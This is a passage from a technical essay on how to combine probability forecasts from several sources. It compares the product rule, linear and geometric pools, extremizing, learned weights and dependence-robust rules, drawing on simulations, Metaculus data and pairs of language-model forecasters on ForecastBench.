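The figure of 0.64 does hold for averaging. The average of any number of such sources has a Brier score of at least 0.64 × 0.16, or about 0.10. But multiplying their forecasts brings the score toward zero as sources are added.

For calibrated sources with equal Brier scores B and conditionally independent evidence, the correlation between errors is

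B / (π(1 − π))

where π is the share of events that happen. The denominator is the Brier score of someone who always forecasts that share. The harder the questions are for the sources, the closer B comes to this denominator, and the closer the correlation comes to 1. Rare events have a similar effect. With the same 80% hints and a prior of 10%, the correlation is 0.83.

Spiro's three models had an average Brier score of 0.175. If they had been calibrated and half the questions had resolved "yes", then even with entirely separate evidence they would have had a correlation of 0.70, not far below the measured 0.77. The correlation that remains once the outcome is fixed would then be (0.77 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70), or about 0.23, and the three models would count as about two independent models instead of 1.2.

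Overconfidence changes this estimate. Suppose the models only ever reported 95% or 5%, and their hints were right 81% of the time, which gives the same Brier score. Forecasts based on separate evidence would then have a correlation of only 0.28. The measured 0.77 would imply an r of about 0.68, making the three models worth about 1.3 independent ones. Spiro found the real models overconfident in the middle of the range, so the answer probably lies between these two cases. Measuring the correlation separately for questions that resolved "yes" and questions that resolved "no" would narrow the range.

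The comparison with human crowds is also doubtful. On evenly split yes/no questions, calibrated people whose errors correlate at 0.2 would need Brier scores of 0.05 or better, even if their evidence were entirely separate. The whole Metaculus crowd scored 0.084 on Spiro's questions, which is worse. The range of 0.1 to 0.3 therefore probably comes from a different kind of forecast or a different measure, and people who answered the same questions as the models might well have had correlations much closer to the models'.

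Estimates of quantities raise the same issue. If four forecasters start from the same expectation about growth, and each has separate evidence that reduces the variance by a tenth, their errors correlate at 0.90, as the econometric models' errors did. Those models were fitted to the same national accounts, so separate evidence is an unlikely explanation for their correlation, but a correlation of 0.90 does not by itself rule it out.

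Differences in priors can still distort the correlation between sources when we compare only questions with the same outcome. Suppose that half the questions have a prior of 10% and half have a prior of 90%, and two sources merely repeat the prior. Among the events that happen, their reports are perfectly correlated, although neither source has any evidence. Subtracting the prior log odds from each report's log odds corrects this, but requires a prior for every question.

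Even then, differences in difficulty between questions can produce a correlation that doesn't make the product rule wrong. The earlier pair of weather forecasters had hints that were right 80% of the time on easy days and 60% on hard ones. Given that it rained, their movements in log odds have a correlation of 0.17, because both forecasters move further on easy days. For two reports of 80%, the normal formula would therefore give about 91%, although the product rule's 94% is exactly right.

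## How can the rule be corrected for correlation?

The product rule adds up each source's shift from the prior, and when the sources are correlated, the sum is usually too large. The corrections differ mainly in how much the decision maker has to know. Scaling the whole sum requires one number, which can be a rough judgment. Giving each source its own weight requires a record of past forecasts, and counting each piece of evidence exactly once requires knowing which sources have seen it.

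### One factor for the whole panel

The simplest correction multiplies the average movement by a factor d:

L* = L₀ + d × (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n

Here L₀ is the prior log odds and xᵢ is source i's reported log odds minus L₀. In terms of odds, the formula raises each source's likelihood ratio to the power d/n. Setting d = 1 gives the geometric pool if the sources share a prior, d = n gives the product rule, and any value in between is a form of extremizing. Under the normal model of log odds, d is the effective number of sources, which is 2.8 for five sources with a correlation of 0.2.

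Many forecasters leave out L₀ and multiply the averaged log odds themselves by d. This pushes the forecast away from 50% instead of away from the prior. Suppose an event has a prior of 10% and five sources all report 20%:

| Factor d | Extremized away from 50% | Extremized away from the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 11% | 27% |
| 2 | 6% | 36% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 86% |

All five sources found evidence for the event, yet extremizing away from 50% gives it a lower probability than any of them did. Extremizing away from 50% and extremizing away from the prior differ by (d−1)L₀, which for d = 5 is the difference between the product rule and the uncorrected product. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that forecasters usually describe extremizing as moving toward the nearest extreme, but that it more precisely means moving directly away from a prior probability.

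Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give two reasons for extremizing in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. One is that random errors pull an average of probabilities toward 50%, because the probability scale is compressed near 0% and 100%. Suppose three people should all say 90%, or 9 to 1, but one errs down to 3 to 1 and another errs up to 27 to 1. Their probabilities are 75%, 90% and 96%, which average 87%. The median is still 90%, and averaging the log odds also gives 90%.

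The other reason is that each forecaster is cautious because they know they are missing information, some of which others in the group have. Averaging keeps that caution even though the group is missing less. Averaging log odds doesn't fix the problem, so this is the reason that matters for correcting the geometric pool. It also explains why the correction should start from the prior, since a forecaster with little information stays near the prior, not near 50%.

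#### Choosing the factor without past data

In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) derive a factor for combining experts' estimates of a quantity, such as economic growth, when the decision maker knows the prior but not how the experts' information overlaps. They measure a rule by how much it reduces the squared error compared with the prior, as a share of the reduction that someone with all the experts' evidence would achieve. They choose the factor with the largest worst-case share.

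No guarantee is possible without some restriction. The two people who each saw one of two coins, and had to say whether the coins matched, had evidence that was worthless separately and decisive together. Neyman and Roughgarden exclude such cases by requiring, roughly, that each additional expert's evidence is worth less the more the group already knows. For n experts, the factor is then

d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1)

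It rises slowly with the number of experts and never exceeds √3, or about 1.73:

| Experts | Factor d | Share guaranteed by a random expert | By the plain average | By extremizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 | 50% | 71% | 76% |
| 3 | 1.42 | 33% | 52% | 60% |
| 5 | 1.53 | 20% | 34% | 41% |

For example, suppose growth has averaged 3% and three models forecast 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. Their average is 1.3%, which is 1.7 points below the prior. Multiplying that gap by 1.42 gives a forecast of 0.6%.

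The factor is small because it has to work both for experts with separate evidence, whose forecasts may need a factor of n, and for experts with identical evidence, whose forecasts need a factor of 1. For two experts, Neyman and Roughgarden prove that no rule can guarantee more than 76%, even if the decision maker knows how often each pair of reports occurs.

A decision maker who knows something about the overlap can do better than this worst-case factor. The proof also concerns squared error on the quantity's own scale. The formula can give impossible answers when applied directly to probabilities. For example, with a prior of 50%, five reports averaging 90% would combine to 111%. Applying the factor to log odds avoids this, but the proof doesn't cover that use.

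#### Where one factor fails

A single factor can be wrong even when the decision maker knows exactly how much the sources share. In the earlier example of three clues, one source knew A and B and the other knew B and C. When all three clues favored the event, both sources reported 94%, and a factor of 1.5 was needed to reach the right odds of 64 to 1.

If clue C points the other way with the same strength, the first source still reports 94%, but the second source's clues cancel and it reports 50%. The right odds are then 4 to 1, or 80%, which requires a factor of 1. A factor of 1.5 would give 89%. Tammet and colleagues simulated a similar arrangement and found that some error remained at every value of the factor.

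### Weights learned from past forecasts

With a record of past questions, the decision maker can give each source its own weight. The usual method is logistic regression on the reported log odds:

L* = b₀ + b₁L₁ + … + bₙLₙ

The computer picks the coefficients that would have given the best log score on the past questions. If every question has the same prior, the constant b₀ accounts for it. The product rule is then the special case in which every weight is 1 and b₀ is (1−n)L₀. If priors vary, the regression should use each source's movement from the prior instead of its log odds.

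The normal model gives a reason for this form. If the movements follow normal distributions with the same covariances under both outcomes, the right answer is a weighted sum, however unequal the sources are. The weights are

w = 2Σ⁻¹m

where m lists the sources' average movements toward the truth and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how the movements vary and vary together once the outcome is fixed. A decision maker can therefore either fit the weights directly or estimate m and Σ and calculate them.

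Learned weights also correct for miscalibration. Tammet and colleagues consider two sources with independent evidence, where one reports double the log odds its evidence justifies and the other reports half. Weights of ½ and 2 correct the two sources exactly, whereas a single weight applied to both cannot.

The same weights can correct for different problems. Two sources may each get a weight of ½ because they are copies of each other, or because they have separate evidence and both exaggerate. The difference matters when one of them drops out, because the remaining source should get a weight of 1 if it was a copy and ½ if it exaggerates.

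For estimates of a quantity, *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) estimates the weights and the amount of extremizing together. Its formula takes a weighted average of the forecasts, with weights that add up to one, and multiplies its distance from the overall mean by a factor α. An ordinary regression of past results on past forecasts gives all of these numbers. The coefficients add up to α, each coefficient divided by α is a weight, and the constant divided by 1−α is the mean. The fitted α can be below one, which pulls the forecast toward the mean. The method requires the same forecasters to have answered several related questions, or to have forecast one recurring event many times.

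#### Why the weights are unstable

The formula for w involves inverting the covariance matrix, which magnifies small errors when sources are highly correlated. Take the earlier pair of calibrated sources, a strong one that moves 1 toward the truth on average and a weak one that moves 0.25. The table shows how the weights depend on the correlation r, and what happens when the strong source reports 80% and the weak one 40%:

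| Correlation r | Weight on the strong source | Weight on the weak source | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 80% |
| 0.7 | 1.27 | −0.78 | 89% |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | −1.67 | 95% |
| 0.9 | 2.89 | −4.21 | 99.7% |

If the true correlation is 0.8 and the decision maker measures it on 50 questions, the measurement will usually fall between 0.7 and 0.9. Chance alone can therefore change the odds from 8 to 1 up to about 300 to 1. Larger panels make this worse because there is more to estimate, with ten variances and 45 correlations for ten sources.

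Fitting the weights directly doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose two econometric models are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.90, as in the previous section, so that the best weights are ½ each. Weights fitted to 46 past forecasts would typically be off by about 0.3, and about one time in eight one of them would be negative. If the errors were uncorrelated, the weights would typically be off by only 0.07.

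For two sources, these erratic weights raise the variance of the combined error by only about 2%, because the two forecasts are usually so close that the division of weight hardly matters. The increase is roughly (n−1)/T for n sources and T past questions, so with ten sources and 46 questions it is about 20%. If the sources are about equally good, equal weights avoid this increase and lose almost no accuracy. The extra error from fitted weights is concentrated in the cases where the sources disagree, which is when the decision maker most needs help.

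A Bayesian approach starts with a prior for the weights, usually centered on equal weights. Suppose the decision maker thinks that the weight on one of the econometric models is probably within 0.2 of ½, and the regression gives 1.1 with a standard error of 0.32. Averaging the two in proportion to their precision gives a weight of 0.67. If the same estimate had come from ten times as many questions, the result would be 0.98.

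This keeps chance from dominating the weights while still letting strong evidence change them. But choosing the prior for the weights also takes judgment, and shrinking doesn't help if the sources change. An economist may adopt a new method, or a company may replace a language model with a new version, and the old record then no longer applies.

### Modelling who knows what

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) models the overlap between sources directly, whereas weights only summarize it. In the model, information is a large pool of small pieces, each of which counts for or against an event, and the event happens if their total is positive. Each forecaster knows the sum of some of the pieces and gives the correct probability based on that sum.

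Vote counting is a similar case. Suppose two candidates have equal chances before the count, and two observers have each counted a share δ of the ballots. A fraction λ of each observer's ballots are also in the other's pile. Each observer sees only the lead in their own pile and reports the probability that candidate A wins.

The formula uses z, the point on the standard normal curve that corresponds to a probability. For 50% z is 0, and for 80% it is 0.84. The model gives the combined forecast as

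z* = (z₁ + z₂) × √(1−δ) / [(1+λ) × √(1 − 2δ/(1+λ))]

Dividing by 1+λ prevents double counting, and for n observers the divisor would be 1+(n−1)λ, just as in the normal model of log odds. The square roots account for how many ballots remain uncounted. A given lead is more decisive when fewer ballots are left. If both observers report 80%, the results are:

| Overlap between the two piles | Each has counted 20% | Each has counted 40% |
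|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 99.8% |
| Half | 88% | 90% |
| Complete | 80% | 80% |

Without any overlap, both forecasts are above the product rule's 94%. The piles are independent before anyone knows the winner, but not afterward. If A won and one pile shows A far ahead, the other pile didn't need to favor A for A to win. The observers' evidence is therefore negatively correlated given the outcome, so the product rule's forecast is too close to 50%. Independence before the outcome is known better describes a panel whose members see parts of what will decide the outcome, while independence given the outcome better describes one whose members see separate signs of it.

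The general version of the formula lets each forecaster have a different share and each pair a different overlap. Satopää and colleagues point out that estimating all of these takes forecasts on many questions. For a single question, they assume that every forecaster has the same share and every pair the same overlap, and estimate the two numbers from the forecasts. This is possible because better-informed forecasters tend to be further from 50%, and forecasters who share a lot of information tend to give similar forecasts.

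The method makes clever use of limited data, but a small panel gives only weak evidence of how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Five forecasts close to 80% could come from five readers of one report or from people whose separate evidence happens to agree, and the method will favor the first explanation. The model also assumes calibrated forecasters and a prior of 50%. Satopää and colleagues left other priors to later work.

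Some of its advice is useful even without estimates. Averaging is about right if forecasters work closely together, but the combined forecast should be much more extreme than the average if they deliberately study different sources. Satopää and colleagues also prove that when forecasters know different amounts, their average on the z scale is more likely than not to need extremizing.

The formula extremizes more when forecasters are better informed, but expertise can also reduce the need for extremizing. Satopää and colleagues report that averages from teams of "superforecasters", the most accurate participants in a large forecasting tournament, often need little or none. They attribute this to heavy overlap in information, since superforecasters work in groups and each already uses most of what is available.

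#### Counting named evidence once

Sometimes the sources can say what they have in common, such as a report they have all read. Let s(k) be the probability of outcome k that the shared evidence alone supports. The correct formula is

combined(k) ∝ p₁(k) × … × pₙ(k) / s(k)^(n−1)

This is the product rule with the shared evidence treated as part of the prior. Suppose two analysts have read the same news story and both report 80%. If the story alone supports 70%, the combined odds are 16 divided by 7/3, which gives 87%. If the story alone supports 80%, neither analyst has added any evidence and the combined forecast is 80%. If it supports 90%, both have found evidence against the event, and the combined forecast is 64%.

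The formula requires each source's private evidence to be independent given the outcome and the shared evidence, and the sources to agree about what the shared evidence means. If they read it differently, the decision maker can use Dietrich's formula for different priors, with each source's reading in place of its prior. The simplest way to get s is to ask each source what it would forecast from the story alone.

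With three or more sources, the decision maker has to keep track of the individual pieces of evidence. Tammet and colleagues show this for a related problem, the chance that at least one of several arguments for a conclusion has only true premises. In their example, three arguments have three premises each, and every premise has an 85% chance of being true. The first argument shares a premise with the second, and the second shares a different one with the third. The right answer is 89.8%. Combining the first two arguments into one number and then adding the third gives 83.2% with a correction for the second shared premise, and 91.7% without it. Both results are wrong because the combined number doesn't show which part of it overlaps with the third argument.

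### When nobody knows the dependence

A decision maker with no record and no list of shared evidence can still look for a rule that is safe under any dependence between the sources. Engineers combine sensor readings with one such rule, covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997. It averages the sources' precisions (one divided by the variance of the error) instead of adding them, as one would if the errors were independent.

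Suppose two instruments locate a ship. One has an error variance of 1 east–west and 4 north–south, and the other has the reverse. Adding the precisions gives 1 + ¼ in each direction, for a variance of 0.8. Averaging the precisions gives 0.625, for a variance of 1.6. Both methods give the same position and differ only in the variance they assign to it. The true variance is 0.8 if the instruments' errors are independent and 1.44 if they are perfectly correlated, so 1.6 never understates it.

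When the sources give whole distributions, covariance intersection amounts to the geometric pool, with weights chosen to make the result as precise as possible. For the earlier pair of coin experts, who had each seen 100 flips, the combined opinion is as strong as one based on 100 flips instead of 200. As Tammet and colleagues note, this avoids double counting when nobody knows the overlap. But the method never accumulates evidence, so a hundred experts who had each seen 100 separate flips would still count as 100 flips.

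*A Maximum Likelihood Approach to Combining Forecasts* (Levy and Razin, 2021) describes a decision maker who asks which relationship between the sources would make the observed forecasts most probable, and then forecasts as if that relationship held. Suppose the prior is 50% and two calibrated sources report 60% and 80%. A calibrated source can report 80% at most 62.5% of the time, because the event must happen in four-fifths of those cases and happens in only half of all cases. The two reports can appear together that often if the source reporting 60% has a blurred version of the other's evidence, but at most 58% of the time if their evidence is conditionally independent. The decision maker therefore concludes that the 60% report adds nothing, and forecasts 80%.

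For yes/no questions, this reasoning leads to a simple rule that multiplies the likelihood ratios of the highest report above the prior and the lowest report below it, and leaves out the rest. Reports of 30%, 60% and 80% combine to 63%, the same as 30% and 80% alone under the product rule. Weatherson similarly advises adopting the report furthest from the prior when one expert knows more. The rule is easy to apply, and copied reports don't change the result. But ten separate pieces of evidence that each justify 80% also combine to 80%, and one overconfident source can decide the result.

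#### Letting calibration do the work

Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, show that a decision maker can sometimes find the right answer without any assumption about independence. For example, a hospital might know how common each type of patient is and what each doctor says about each type, but not how often each type has the disease. If the doctors are calibrated, each forecast gives an equation involving the unknown rates.

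In an example from Tang and Zhang, there are three equally common types. One expert gives 30% for types 1 and 2 and 70% for type 3. The other gives 10% for type 1 and 60% for types 2 and 3. So type 1 has a rate of 10%, and since types 1 and 2 average 30%, type 2 must have a rate of 50%. Type 3 has a rate of 70%. The table compares these rates with what the usual formulas would give:

| Patient type | First expert | Second expert | Right forecast | Linear pool | Product rule |
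|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 6% |
| 2 | 30% | 60% | 50% | 45% | 46% |
| 3 | 70% | 60% | 70% | 65% | 82% |

Tang and Zhang want a combined expert that stays calibrated under every set of rates that fits the equations, is at least as informative as a chosen expert from the panel, and cannot be improved with the information available. They prove that a computer can find one efficiently if the combined expert may choose at random between different forecasts for the same type of patient. If it must always give the same forecast for the same type, the problem is NP-hard (no known fast method works in general), even with two experts, one of whom always reports the base rate.

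The method requires exactly calibrated experts and a record of what each one reports for each type. Even then, the equations may not determine the answer. Satopää and colleagues describe a case with four equally likely types, A to D. Suppose one expert reports 60% for A and B and 40% for C and D, while the other reports 60% for A and C and 40% for B and D. When both report 60%, the type must be A. But the equations allow A's rate to be anything from 40% to 100%, because raising the rates of A and D and lowering those of B and C by the same amount changes none of the reports. Tang and Zhang's approach can then produce nothing more informative than either expert alone.

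## Does multiplying beat averaging?

A decision maker who has no track record for the sources and doesn't know what evidence they share usually has to use a simple formula. The linear pool is exact when one source is right and nobody knows which, as in the "Cambridge" example, while the product rule is exact when the sources have separate evidence and a common prior. Forecasters who argue about a default rule seldom propose the full product, though. They mostly disagree about which average to use, and the geometric pool interests them because it works on the same log-odds scale as the product.

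### Two averages and their defenders

Mennen argues for the linear pool in *Average probabilities, not log odds*. Sevilla, who described the problem of merging outcomes, argues for the geometric pool. Mennen's main argument is the earlier example in which averaging log odds gave three exhaustive outcomes 32.5% each, for a total of 97.5%. The linear pool cannot do this, because any sum that holds for every expert's probabilities also holds for their averages.

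Mennen rejects rescaling the three figures because asking about B and C as well could then only raise the forecast for A. Anyone who knows in advance that a forecast will rise should have raised it already. This objection doesn't apply to a single yes/no question, where the geometric pool's probabilities for "yes" and "no" always add up to one.

Sevilla's main complaint about the linear pool is that it almost ignores very low probabilities. Suppose an outsider gives an event 10% and a well-informed insider gives it 0.1%. The linear pool gives 5.05% and the geometric pool gives 1.04%. If the insider says 0.01% instead, the linear pool falls only to 5.005%, while the geometric pool falls to 0.33%.

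Mennen gives three replies. First, a very low probability need not rest on strong evidence. If one expert gives every possible sequence of 20 coin flips the same tiny chance, and another gives one particular sequence 10%, the second expert is making the surprising claim. Second, a single unreliable source can move an average of log odds by any amount, but can move an average of probabilities only a little. Third, decisions depend on probabilities. If an event matters enough, the chance that the 10% expert is right deserves more attention than the difference between 0.1% and 0.01%.

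Two examples from the comments on Mennen's essay show that the reported probabilities alone can't determine whether multiplying or averaging is better. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth wrongly puts it at 1 in 10. The linear pool gives about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain. In the second, ten people give the same probabilities for your catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine are guessing from the length of the sequence, but the tenth is right, having looked it up and found it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus.

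Mennen also claims that averaging log odds is never the correct thing to do. That is too strong, because it gives the exact answer when two sources have separate evidence and both double their log odds. Another commenter simulated a more natural case, in which calibrated experts each look at the same unfolding process once, at a random time. The expert who looked last knows the most. Nobody knows who that was, but more extreme forecasts tend to be later. Averaging log odds gives those forecasts more influence than averaging probabilities does, and it did better across a wide range of settings. Mennen first objected that the simulated experts were overconfident, then accepted that they were not.

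#### Pooling before or after shared evidence

Sevilla also cites a property called external Bayesianity. A pooling rule has it if the group reaches the same forecast whether it pools first and then updates on shared evidence, or updates first and then pools. Suppose two experts give an event 20% and 80%, and then both learn of a test result that is four times as likely if the event will happen:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Multiplied |
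|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% | 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Pool first, then update | | | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Update first, then pool | 50% | 94% | 72% | 80% | 94% |

Only the geometric pool gives the same answer both ways. Multiplying counts the test twice when both experts have already used it.

Mennen replied that the test should also change how much the group trusts each expert. Suppose the result appears in 80% of cases where the event happens and 20% where it doesn't. Expert 1 gave this result a 32% probability, and expert 2 gave it 68%. With these probabilities as its new weights, the linear pool gives 0.32 × 50% + 0.68 × 94% = 80%, the same as pooling first. So the linear pool is also externally Bayesian, provided that the group keeps updating the weights. Sevilla considers external Bayesianity a weaker argument than results on real forecasts.

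#### The score and the average

In a reply to Sevilla, Eric Neyman linked the choice of average to the choice of score. Suppose two experts say 10% and 50%, and the baseline is to copy one of them at random. On the Brier score, the linear pool's 30% beats the baseline's expected score by 0.04 whether or not the event happens, and no other forecast guarantees a larger improvement. On the log score, the geometric pool, which averages log odds, gives 25% and the largest guaranteed improvement, 0.11. Neyman still thought that averaging log odds would do better in practice on both scores.

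### What the wrong rule costs

Tammet and colleagues measured what happens when someone uses a rule in a situation it doesn't fit. They simulated 100,000 questions in each of ten situations where the right probability is known, and compared each rule's log score with the score from forecasting that probability. They report the difference in bits, which can be explained with a bettor who splits their money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to their forecast, at even odds. With 100 dollars and a forecast of 80%, the bettor ends up with 160 dollars if the event happens and 40 if it doesn't. Losing one bit means ending up with half as much money as someone who bets on the right probabilities.

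Five of the situations involve other kinds of input, such as the strength of arguments for and against a claim. The table shows the loss per question in the remaining five:

| Situation | Exact rule | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Multiplied | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two readings of a question, one of them intended | Linear pool | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 | 0.060 |
| Separate evidence, prior of 50% | Multiplying | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 | 0.415 |
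| Separate evidence, but both sources double their log odds | Geometric pool | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 | 0.382 |
| Two unrelated attempts at a task: does either succeed? | One minus the chance that both fail | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.269 | 0.277 |
| The same, but the stronger attempt succeeds whenever the weaker one does | The higher report | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.118 | 0.125 |

The linear pool loses 0.089 bits on separate evidence but still captures about four-fifths of the information in the sources. Multiplying loses almost the same amount on alternative readings, 0.085 bits, but that makes it worse than ignoring the sources and always forecasting 50%. For example, when two sources in that simulation reported 60% and 90%, the right answer was 75% and multiplying gave 93%.

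The geometric pool loses almost nothing in the first situation and 0.070 bits in the second, so it looks like a cautious choice for someone who can't tell which situation they are in. But small losses compound, and a bettor who uses the linear pool and loses 0.089 bits per question has 1/478 as much money after 100 questions as one who multiplies.

Leaving out the prior also makes forecasts worse. When Tammet and colleagues repeated the second situation with a prior of 30%, the product rule was exact, but multiplying without dividing out the prior lost 0.056 bits per question.

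#### Half-shared evidence

In another simulation, both sources saw one shared hint that was right 80% of the time, and each also had a private hint that was right 75% of the time. Tammet and colleagues raised both sources' odds to the same power and looked for the best one. A power of 1 is the uncorrected product and a power of ½ is the geometric pool. The best was 0.6, and it still lost 0.044 bits per question. The table shows where the loss comes from when the shared hint points to "yes":

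| Private hints | Share of questions | Reports | Right forecast | Forecast with the power 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree with the shared hint | 46% | 92%, 92% | 97% | 95% |
| One agrees | 38% | 92%, 57% | 80% | 84% |
| Neither agrees | 16% | 57%, 57% | 31% | 59% |

The last row accounts for about five-sixths of the loss. Both sources have the same 4-to-1 evidence for the event, and each has its own 3-to-1 evidence against it, so each reports a probability slightly above 50%. Their combined evidence is 4-to-1 for the event and 9-to-1 against it, which puts the correct forecast below 50%. Multiplying the two reports and raising the product to any positive power still gives a forecast above 50%.

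In the earlier case where one source doubles its log odds and the other halves them, the best common power loses 0.100 bits per question.

All these simulations use two sources and a known mechanism. They measure how much a mistaken assumption worsens the combined forecast, but not how often real sources fit each assumption.

### Why accuracy can't tell the rules apart

With two reports p and q, the linear pool, the geometric pool and the multiplied forecast always fall on the same side of 50%, so counting right and wrong calls can't show which is better. The linear pool is above 50% when p + q > 1. The multiplied forecast is above 50% when pq > (1−p)(1−q). The right-hand side expands to 1 − p − q + pq, so this condition is also p + q > 1. The geometric pool takes the square root of both sides, which leaves the condition unchanged.

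This holds only for two sources and without a prior correction. With three reports of 10%, 65% and 80%, the linear pool gives 52%, but the log odds add up to a negative number, so the geometric pool and the multiplied forecast are both below 50%. Dividing out a prior can also change the answer. The two doctors who each reported 41% from a prior of 15% should reach 74%, but every rule that ignores the prior gives less than 50%.

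The two rules can lead to different decisions at thresholds other than 50%. Tammet and colleagues consider someone who must decide whether to send an answer for review or release it unchecked. If a review costs 20% of the loss from releasing a faulty answer, it is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above 20%. Two reports of 30% average 30%, so the linear pool favors a review. If the reports rest on separate evidence, the right figure is 16%, and the review wastes money. In the simulation with separate evidence, the loss per question exceeded that of perfect foresight by 0.182 for the linear pool and 0.165 for multiplying. At a threshold of 50%, the losses were the same.

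### Tournament results

The best-known evidence for extremizing comes from a forecasting tournament. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) combined forecasts by about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The extremized geometric pool had the best Brier score of the rules they compared. The plain geometric pool beat the linear pool and the median but did worse than some of the more complex methods.

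A commenter on Sevilla's argument ran a similar comparison on 847 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus. Half of the questions had 78 forecasters or more. The table shows the results with recent forecasts weighted more heavily, as Metaculus does, and with equal weights (lower scores are better):

| Rule | Brier, recent weighted | Log, recent weighted | Brier, equal weights | Log, equal weights |
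|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Geometric pool | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Geometric pool, extremized by 2.5 | 0.115 | 0.386 | 0.131 | 0.430 |

The geometric pool beat the linear pool in all four columns. Extremizing by 2.5 helped slightly in one column and hurt in the other three, mostly on the log score, which penalizes confident mistakes more. The weighting mattered more than the choice of average. Favoring recent forecasts improved the geometric pool's log score by 0.039, while switching from the linear to the geometric pool improved the log score by 0.022.

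Sevilla then tried a smaller factor of 1.5, and the extremized pool came out ahead on recent questions. The commenter was not persuaded, because almost any crowd will benefit in hindsight from some factor. By Metaculus's own measure, its crowd was 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% since, so a factor that suited the old forecasts might be wrong for new ones. To check, the commenter chose the factor that worked best on the latest 100 resolved questions and applied it to the next ones. Over the last 200 or so questions, this method performed almost the same as the median and the plain geometric pool.

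Mennen suggested that the geometric pool succeeds because it usually gives more extreme forecasts than the linear pool, which would help with an underconfident crowd for the same reason that extremizing does. If so, the two averages should perform equally well once each is extremized by its own best factor. Sevilla tested this on the Metaculus questions with factors from 1 to 3. The best Brier scores were identical, and the extremized geometric pool was slightly ahead on the log score. Sevilla chose the factors on the same questions, so this small advantage might not hold on new ones, but the result supports much of Mennen's explanation.

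In the Metaculus comparison, taking the geometric mean of the "yes" probabilities without rescaling it did even better than the geometric pool, with a log score of 0.368 against 0.370. Skipping the rescaling makes every forecast a little too low, which helped here because the crowd overestimated how often events would happen. Sevilla found that this rule lost to the geometric pool when the questions were reversed so that "yes" became "no", and in a later rerun it no longer won even on the original questions. A rule can therefore win a comparison by correcting a bias that has nothing to do with how the sources' evidence is related.

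### Pairs of language models

Peng and colleagues asked whether two weaker language models together could match a stronger one. They took forecasts by 70 models from ForecastBench, a public test that collects forecasts on unresolved questions and scores them later. They sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 yes/no questions that all its members had answered. In each group they identified the model with the best Brier score and combined every pair of the others, 1,121 pairs in all.

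Peng and colleagues fitted the weights for two of the rules on half of the questions and scored every rule on the other half. The learned linear rule multiplies each model's probability by a weight and adds the results. The learned log-odds rule does the same with log odds. Both rules' weights can't be negative, but they don't have to add up to one.

| Rule | Pairs that match or beat the strongest model | Pairs at least as good as both members | Groups with a successful pair |
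|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear weights | 28.1% | 95.7% | 11 of 16 |
| Learned log-odds weights | 7.5% | 91.2% | 8 of 16 |
| Linear pool | 6.2% | 65.7% | 8 of 16 |
| Geometric pool | 4.6% | 61.5% | 8 of 16 |
| Log odds added and multiplied by 0.56 | 3.9% | 54.0% | 9 of 16 |
| Product rule, average of the reports as the prior | 3.6% | 53.5% | 5 of 16 |
| Same, with the guess shifted | 3.2% | 55.5% | 6 of 16 |

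The rules closest to the product did worst on most measures. The learned log-odds weights could have added up to 2, as in the uncorrected product, but in the best pair from each group they added up to between 0.76 and 1.58. About half of the sums were within 0.1 of 1, as in the geometric pool. Either strongly correlated or overconfident models would produce weights like these.

Learned linear weights appear to be the clear winner, but they lower every forecast when they add up to less than one. In one group of older models, the best pair had weights of 0.53 and 0.13, which turn two reports of 80% into 53% and two reports of 40% into 27%. The log-odds rule can't shift all forecasts toward "no" because it has no constant term and always leaves 50% at 50%. If the models overestimate how often events happen, as the Metaculus crowd did, lowering every forecast gives the linear rule an advantage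 that doesn't come from combining sources.

The results on finance questions suggest that this matters. The learned linear rule matched or beat the strongest model for 82% of pairs on those questions, compared with 11% for the learned log-odds rule. On politics questions, the figures were much closer, at 22% and 17%. In one finance group, the best linear pair gave its second model a weight of zero, so it simply multiplied the first model's probabilities by 0.54. This gave a Brier score of 0.201, compared with 0.247 for the group's strongest model.

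Peng and colleagues checked whether correcting the models one at a time would explain the gains. They fitted a slope and a constant to each weaker model's log odds. The best corrected model matched the strongest model in 7 of the 16 groups, but it matched the best pair in only 2. So correcting individual models explains part of the gain, and combining them seems to add more.

Adding more models helped little. With learned linear weights, the number of groups with a successful combination was 11 for pairs, 12 for sets of three, and 11 for sets of four or five.

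The figure of 11 groups out of 16 also overstates how often someone who had to choose a pair in advance would succeed. Peng and colleagues used the test scores to identify the strongest model and the eligible pairs, and they counted a group as a success if any of its pairs succeeded. The 28% success rate among individual pairs is a better guide to how an arbitrary pair would perform. The researchers also split the questions at random, although some are parts of the same larger question, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities or in only one. Related questions can therefore end up in both halves, which makes the learned weights look more reliable than they would be on new topics.

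### Choosing one forecaster instead

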